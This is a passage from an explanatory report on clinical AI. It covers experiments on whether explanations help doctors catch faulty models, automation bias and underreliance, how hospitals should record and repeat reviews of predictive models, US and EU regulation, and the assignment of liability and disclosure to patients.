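The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the normal model raised it, and the explanations did not clearly prevent the loss. The 95% interval for their benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, so they may have prevented more than half of the loss or none of it. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heat map can highlight part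 of a lung, but it cannot show that the model based its diagnosis on the patient being 85.

Later studies have mostly measured whether explanations improve diagnosis when the model works. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right in 82.5% of readings, which rose to 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain from the heat map was small enough to be chance. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested ten sonographers estimating the age of a fetus. Adding explanations to the prediction brought no significant gain, and some of the sonographers did worse with them. But *Dermatologist-like explainable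 AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports an improvement, so the kind of explanation and the task seem to matter.

### Skin diagnoses by physicians and the public

The 2023 result suggested that clinicians follow bad advice whether or not they see an explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) challenges this for doctors but not for the public. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

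In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 pictures were melanomas. The model was always wrong about two of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar pictures, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that can read images. With written explanations, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the model was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. With only the prediction and confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6.

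Written explanations still gave the larger average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8, because the model was usually right. At those rates, the gain would disappear only if the model were wrong about 39% of the time. A study that reports average accuracy can therefore find a benefit even if people have become worse at noticing errors.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the three most likely diagnoses for pictures of various skin diseases. Wrong predictions from the model hardly changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases before they saw the model's prediction, and a physician who is already wrong cannot lose accuracy by switching to another wrong answer. The number of physicians who switched to the model's wrong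 diagnosis would be a better measure. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more persuasive, because the students relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

The physicians also did not use much of the good advice. With help, their first choice was right about a third of the time, and one of their three choices was right about 60% of the time. The model was right for roughly 79% of the pictures.

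### When ignoring the model does more harm

Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which neglect of good advice was a bigger problem than reliance on bad advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), who ran the trial, gave an earlier account of it in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced doctors and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. In separate sessions, each of them read every scan once without AI, once with a prediction, and once with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The advice was correct for 80% of the scans.

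When the marked advice was correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI. A doctor who would read a scan correctly 80% of the time without AI would read it correctly about 88% of the time with this advice. Because the comparison is with no AI, part of the gain comes from the prediction rather than the marks. The comparison also covers only correct advice, so it doesn't show whether marks help doctors notice a wrong prediction. Gaube and colleagues also report that marked advice made doctors less likely to dismiss the AI when it was right, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding.

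The mix of cases also affects which mistake leads to more misread scans. Of 50 scans, 40 came with correct advice and ten with wrong advice. A doctor misled by 30% of the wrong advice would misread three scans, while one who wrongly overruled just 10% of the correct advice would misread four. The more accurate a model is, the more errors doctors can introduce by overruling it, even if they are quite good at judging when to do so.

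Marks on a scan may also help more than heat maps because a radiologist can check the outlined spot for blood. In the biased-model experiment, by contrast, a clinician would have had to work out from a coloured area that the model was responding to age.

*Calibrating Reliance* tested over 300 medical professionals on tasks such as reading knee scans and heart tracings. Participants gave their own answer first and then saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. They relied on the AI appropriately less than half the time, and they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

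### Telling doctors when a model is reliable

A hospital could tell the doctor how reliable the model is for patients like the current one, instead of explaining the prediction. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) recommends this to designers of clinical decision support. Its evidence is a study of 272 people. According to its abstract, telling participants the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them its accuracy on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

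The participants in the underlying study were American adults recruited online, not clinicians. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) reported the study in *Beyond Predictions*, which was written by four of the later paper's five authors. Participants guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age, job and education. The model was a random forest that was right 80% of the time. To estimate its accuracy on similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the forest would be wrong. Each branch of the tree ended in a group of similar people, and participants saw how often the forest had been right for that group. The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the forest's mistakes.

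| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

The abstract of the 2026 paper leaves out that showing the model's own confidence worked at least as well as showing its accuracy on similar cases. Both groups did better than the group without AI by a statistically significant margin, but the researchers recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Showing accuracy on similar cases led to results 1.9 points better than showing overall accuracy. With about 55 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

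The claim about wrong but confident predictions is misleading. For half of the forest's errors, the researchers deliberately chose cases where both the model's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were high. In these cases, showing accuracy on similar cases nearly doubled the odds that people followed the wrong advice, compared with showing the prediction alone. Showing confidence nearly tripled the odds, but the difference between the two displays was not significant. When the figures were low, as they should be for an error, each display reduced the odds by 40% to 45%.

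*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) describes two experiments in which participants failed to adjust their trust when an AI's stated confidence did not match its accuracy. Telling them about the mismatch made them rely less on overconfident advice, but it also made them ignore more good advice, so the overall outcome did not significantly improve.

Hospitals could start by warning doctors about weaknesses they have already measured. The second Epic sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the screen could display a warning about this beside the score until the result arrives. Doctors would not have to interpret a percentage, but the hospital should still test whether the warning changes what they do.

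### Why people miss faults

Clinicians readily invent a medical reason for a strange pattern, as the Münster panel noticed about itself. A language model can also supply the reason for them. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V explained a wrong melanoma prediction by pointing out that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match. The explanations relied on real but ambiguous signs more often than on invented ones, which were rare, so a reader who checked the picture would find some support for them.

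Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. A 2026 study by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, reported by Khusainov (2026) in the Russian medical news site Medical Insider, shows that this bias can be strong. In two online experiments, 223 doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI classified patients as more or less likely to respond, and after each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following a wrong classification although the results contradicted it. In one experiment, they did not recognise that the drug had no effect.

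Doctors also tend to count the same evidence twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023) found that radiologists did not allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If a shadow on an X-ray looks like pneumonia to both, the AI's agreement adds little, because the same shadow may have misled both. They also gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, so they could be too sceptical of the AI in one case and too easily reassured by it in another.

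Most of these studies gave people a screen free of distractions and a task with a clear end, and emergency doctors have neither. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports a trial in which tired doctors stopped opening an accurate tool. When using a tool takes an extra click, fatigue may lead doctors to neglect it rather than trust it blindly. If the score appears automatically, a tired doctor might accept it without checking.

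Over time, doctors may lose the skill they need to catch errors. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find polyps during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It did not test whether doctors could spot a wrong AI result, but a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided is less able to notice when the AI has missed one.

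### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is easy and sensible, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Xu and colleagues tried both orders and found no difference in final accuracy. However, when the AI's answer came first, more participants got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Among physicians given written explanations, the increase was 19 percentage points, but with about 19 physicians in each group, that is only three or four people. The professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* all answered first and still often used the advice badly. Answering first at least records the doctor's independent judgment, which makes it possible to measure how often doctors change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

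The format of a written explanation can also affect how well clinicians judge a model's advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists advice from a language model in several forms. Step-by-step reasoning raised diagnostic accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI and by 7.2% compared with the answer alone. A list of possible diagnoses did worse and, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, increased the risk that radiologists would follow wrong suggestions, although doctors are used to such lists. A radiologist can check each reasoning step against the image, even if the steps had little influence on the model's answer.

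The most promising way to help a panel notice faults is to tell reviewers which kinds to look for and give them a tool that tests for each one. Adebayo and colleagues found that neither the warning nor the tool was enough alone, though this is one result from people judging dog pictures. The approach also does not help with faults nobody has thought of. A hospital can test it on its own panel by planting some faults that reviewers were told about and a few that they were not, then comparing how often they catch each kind.

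Agarwal and colleagues go further, arguing that unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's information with their own, a hospital should usually give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. This would avoid automation bias in the cases radiologists read alone and keep them in practice. But no doctor would check the AI's cases, so the hospital would depend entirely on tests it had run beforehand to find any faults in the AI.

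## Recording the review and assigning responsibility

A hospital that relies on a panel's review, or on tests it ran before release, may later have to show what it checked. By then the vendor may have replaced the model, and the nurse who raised the only objection may work elsewhere. The hospital therefore needs a written record that someone who took no part in the review or testing can follow.

### What to write down

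The record should state the exact version of the model, the dates of its training data, the label, the alert cut-off and the use the hospital approved. The approved use matters as much as the version, as the asthma rule showed.

The developers should file a copy of every definition, curve and table that the panel saw, rather than a link, which may later lead to a newer version. They should also list what the panel did not see, such as features below the cut-off in a ranked list, or a later reader may assume that the panel approved them.

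The record should state each reviewer's role and any interest in the result, such as a share in the company or a paper about the model. It should keep the reviewers' individual answers from before and after they saw the curves, the reason for each dispute, what the developers found when they investigated it, and who still disagreed at the end. The developers then add their changes and all their tests, including those where a change made no difference.

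An entry for one disputed feature of an invented sepsis model might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and use | Version 3.1, trained on stays from 2022 to 2025; alerts emergency doctors at a score of 25 |
| Feature | Whether staff ordered a lactate test in the past six hours |
| Shown to the panel | An order multiplies the odds of sepsis by 1.8; chosen in 97% of resamples |
| Reviewers | Emergency doctor, ward nurse, laboratory technician; the developer answered questions but did not vote |
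| Answers before the effect was shown | Doctor: keep. Nurse: remove. Technician: keep |
| Answers afterwards | Doctor: keep. Nurse: remove. Technician: remove |
| Dispute | Nurse: staff order the test when they already suspect sepsis. Doctor: the order is known in time and predicts well |
| Check of the records | In 118 of 200 septic patients with an alert, the order came before the alert |
| Change | Order removed, lactate result kept; the doctor still disagreed |
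| Test on later patients | AUC 0.85 with the order and 0.83 without; before any sign of suspicion, 0.74 and 0.75 (difference 0.01, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.04) |
| Remaining doubt | A lactate result exists only if someone ordered the test |
| Review again if | The model, the site or the laboratory method changes, or staff start testing every patient's lactate on arrival |

The order improves the AUC, as the doctor said, but the improvement disappears when the developers count only scores from before staff suspected sepsis, which is when an alert would be most useful. The remaining doubt is worth recording because the next panel might otherwise think that removing the order had solved the problem.

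A second, running log should record what doctors do with the scores. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists the fields for user feedback on decision support in certified record software: the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and the user's comments. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on US health AI policy from Nonalgorithmic, suggests also recording how long each review took.

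### When to review again

A retrained model needs a new review because its curves may have changed even if its feature list hasn't. The developers can overlay the old and new curves and send the panel only the ones that differ. A new site calls for different questions, mainly about how staff there record each value. A change in the records at the old site, like the new clotting test in Münster, does too.

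Other triggers come from monitoring. Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, says that hospitals using predictive models should control, among other things, calibration (whether predicted risks match what happens), alert thresholds, data drift and alert burden. For generative models, Ko adds version management and human verification. The hospital should set its limits before it sees the results, because poor results are easier to excuse when the limits are not already fixed.

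The Massachusetts figures for the second Epic sepsis model imply about 140 alerts per 1,000 stays. If a hospital has 1,000 stays a month, chance alone gives this count a standard deviation of about

√(1,000 × 0.14 × 0.86) = 11

so the hospital could call the panel back whenever the count falls below 107 or rises above 173. Those limits are three standard deviations away, and chance would cross them only about once in 30 years.

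Alert counts are available immediately, but a faulty model can send the usual number of alerts about the wrong patients. The hospital should also check what share of sepsis cases the alert catches (its sensitivity), which takes longer. With about 33 cases a month, the hospital would need three months of data to estimate a sensitivity of 62% to within about ten percentage points, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for a year.

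### What to publish

Researchers who publish a prediction model can follow TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard with a 27-item checklist from Gary Collins and colleagues (2024). To follow it, they must define each feature, state how and when staff measured it, explain how they chose the initial features, report the number of patients and outcomes in every analysis, and give enough detail for others to run the model on new patients. Readers would know how many patients were in the Toronto delirium test if its report had followed the checklist.

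TRIPOD+AI is not legally binding, and a badly built model can meet every item if its makers describe it fully. The guideline has no separate item for a panel's review of selected features. Researchers could fill that gap by publishing the panel's record as a supplement to show which features the clinicians removed and why.

### US law

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a professional can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must work from medical information and offer recommendations to a health professional. Its makers must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, and not to rely primarily on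 the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains its reading of these criteria in guidance that developers do not have to follow. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced one issued three weeks earlier. For the last criterion, it recommends telling the professional in plain language:

- what the software is for, and for which patients
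- which inputs it needs and how staff should obtain them
- how its makers developed and tested it, and on whose data
- what is unusual or unknown about the current patient, such as a missing value.

The FDA recommends this even for complex or proprietary software. It does not ask for every feature's weight or curve, although it notes that professionals understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. With good documentation, a vendor could probably satisfy much of the list even if no doctor could trace how the model reached its output.

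Software for urgent decisions fails the test, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its output and automation bias gets worse under pressure. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. By that reasoning, Mrs. Berg's sepsis alert would probably be a device. Software that reads X-rays is a device however well its output is explained.

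The test depends on what the makers intend and enable, so it does not show that doctors review the basis or would notice a fault if they did. The experiments with faulty models give little reason to assume either. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing, and a test with planted errors would be a natural way to do it.

Most US hospitals get their predictive models from the vendor of their record software, and a different office, ONC, certifies that software. ONC also ran the hospital survey, under the name ASTP. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about that tool, in a list often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic, these facts include who built and paid for the tool, its known limits, its training data and its performance. The list never had to include every feature the tool used, but vendors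 had to disclose whether it used characteristics such as race or age.

This requirement is about to end. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from Congress's audit office (GAO), confirms that ONC published a rule called HTI-5 on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 28 December. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that the rule removes the model cards, the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks, and the duty to keep both up to date. ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have dropped 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria. The final rule dropped only 14 but still removed the model cards, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing them.

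ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Opponents replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose and oversee these tools. The reply is convincing because a review panel needs most of the information on the cards before it can start. A hospital that still wants this information will have to require it in its contract and ask for it again at every update.

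The discrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A panel's feature list is a good place to start, although it would not reveal a faulty label like the one in the cost-based algorithm.

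### EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on developers and hospitals, but most of the duties relevant here do not apply yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, until an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

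Most diagnostic software is in the later group because it counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess. Emergency patient triage software is on the list of stand-alone uses, so the earlier date may apply to it.

| Article of the AI Act | Main duty | AI in medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Developers must give hospitals instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and inputs, and make its output possible to interpret | From 2 August 2028 |
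| 14, human oversight | Developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it | From 2 August 2028 |
| 26, duties of users | Hospitals must give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the system's logs | From 2 August 2028; the duty to inform patients covers only the listed stand-alone uses |
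| 86, right to an explanation | Hospitals must explain the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects a person, and the main elements of that decision | Not covered unless the use is also on the list, as emergency triage is |

Many patients will therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even after 2028. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions, but that right seldom helps when a doctor makes the final decision. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. It is unsettled whether a medical score that doctors nearly always follow could also count.

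Systems already on the market by the relevant date get a grace period, which ends when their makers significantly change the design. Version numbers in the review record may therefore have legal consequences. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these duties would not apply directly, so hospitals should check the law again before 2028. EU device law already applies to the software.

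### Who answers for harm?

Suppose Mrs. Berg's sepsis score is too low because the model has no blood count for her, and her doctor sends her home, and she dies there. The vendor mentioned this weakness in its manual. The review panel never asked how long the laboratory takes to return blood counts. The hospital put no warning on the screen, and the doctor relied on the score alone. The vendor, the panel, the hospital and the doctor all contributed to her death.

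In a US malpractice case, the court would ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. Following a score is not a complete defence, especially when the patient was visibly confused and feverish. The hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence and can also be liable for its own, such as careless selection or upkeep of equipment. Its liability for employees would normally extend to panel members who work for it, so a claim about their review would usually be against the hospital.

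A claim against the vendor is less predictable. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product to which strict liability applies, and the vendor would argue that it had warned the hospital. In the EU, a new product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. National law still mostly governs claims against doctors and hospitals for their own mistakes.

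A detailed record can be used against the hospital, for example if it shows that managers ignored a nurse's warning. Some US laws keep certain internal safety reviews out of court, but whether they protect a review of an algorithm may depend on the state and on how the hospital organised the review. A hospital might keep only a short summary to reduce this risk, but it would then struggle to show that it had been careful, and the next panel would lose the information it needs.

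Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which law exists but nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a system. Agyei separates legal liability from professional accountability, the hospital's own governance and oversight by regulators. The distinction is useful because a hospital can decide who must act on a drop in sensitivity without waiting for a court to decide who pays. The framework covers the whole life of a system, including how to investigate incidents and compensate patients, but it is a proposal and not a summary of existing duties.

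### Does a named reviewer only absorb the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the operator nearest to an accident takes the blame and protects the system and its makers. Elish developed the idea from accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where operators had only limited control over the automation.

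The objection applies well to clinical AI. A hospital can name a doctor as the human check even if the doctor can't examine or change the model. US law gives vendors a reason to want this arrangement, since software can avoid device regulation partly because a professional is supposed to review the basis for its recommendations. Doctors also take a legal risk when they overrule the AI. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if they heard that an AI had found it.

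There is a case for naming someone in the record, because people tend not to take responsibility for a fault when everyone shares it. But this doesn't justify naming the person with the least control. Article 26 of the AI Act takes a better approach by requiring hospitals to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, went further in 2022, arguing that an agency should have to show that people can oversee an algorithm effectively before relying on their oversight. A hospital could meet that standard by planting faults and testing whether reviewers find them.

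A log can also show whether reviewers have any real influence. Medicare, the US health insurer for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide in advance whether it will pay for certain treatments. Citing records released after a lawsuit, Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests. If the clinicians left the AI's approvals alone, they reversed 22 of every 38 requests that it had not approved, or 58%. The reviewers clearly did not just accept the AI's results, although the figures do not show whether the reviewers were right.

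The fairest rule is probably that people answer for what they could have known and changed:

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, label, design, instructions | Defects, and weaknesses they knew about but did not disclose |
| Hospital | Purchase, approved use, screen, monitoring | Using the model outside its limits or failing to watch it |
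| Panel | Its questions, checks and advice | Skipping an agreed check or leaving out an objection |
| Treating clinician | The decision about one patient | Ignoring what the patient, the chart or a clear warning showed |

Under this division of responsibility, Mrs. Berg's doctor is accountable for sending home a confused patient with a fever, but not for failing to guess that the model needed a blood count. This works only if the panel can stop a model's release or send its objection to someone who can.

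### When software prepares the order

The division becomes harder to apply when software does more than advise. Liu and Liu (2026) describe five levels, from A0 to A4, in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. For Mrs. Berg, software at A0 might display her lactate results, and at A1 it might recommend a check for sepsis. At A2 it could prepare an antibiotic order for her doctor to approve. At A3 it could order another lactate test within set limits without asking anyone, and at A4 it could keep adjusting her treatment plan.

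Liu and Liu assign a level to each action in a particular workflow, so the same product can be at A1 for antibiotics and A3 for blood tests. At A2, the doctor must give explicit and informed approval for the specific patient. From A3 on, nobody approves the individual action, so it makes little sense to hold the doctor on duty responsible for approving it. Responsibility then falls more heavily on whoever gave the system permission to act.

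Liu and Liu propose a written scope of practice, like those for nurses and junior doctors, that states what the software may do and under what conditions. If a condition is not met, the software loses the permission that depends on it. For example, a hospital could suspend automatic orders whenever the laboratory connection is down. They note that the levels do not show that any system is safe, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice. A move to a higher level should trigger a new panel review even if the model is unchanged, because an error that a doctor used to catch may now reach the patient.

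### Telling patients

Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, argues that US doctors should tell patients when AI has played a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Rodriguez starts from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case under which doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important to a decision. Courts already treat a change of surgeon, a trainee's involvement or an outside service's reading of a scan as relevant to patients, and Rodriguez concludes that an algorithm's part in the judgement is just as relevant.

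The proposed rule is modest. Doctors would not have to explain how the algorithm works, and patients could not insist on care without it. It is hard to decide when a background tool matters enough to a patient's care to require disclosure. A program that moves Mrs. Berg's scan up the queue might affect her more than one that suggests a diagnosis her doctor had already made. If hospitals disclose every tool to be safe, patients will get another form, which they will sign without reading. Some states have acted before the courts. Texas, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their treatment.

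Mrs. Berg is more likely to spot the wrongly copied diabetes entry if the hospital tells her the main reasons for her score, not only that AI was involved. It could do so in two sentences: "A computer program flagged you as possibly having sepsis, mainly because of your blood pressure, your lactate and your diabetes. Your doctor has examined you and agrees." The hospital should include the second sentence only if the doctor has examined her and agreed.
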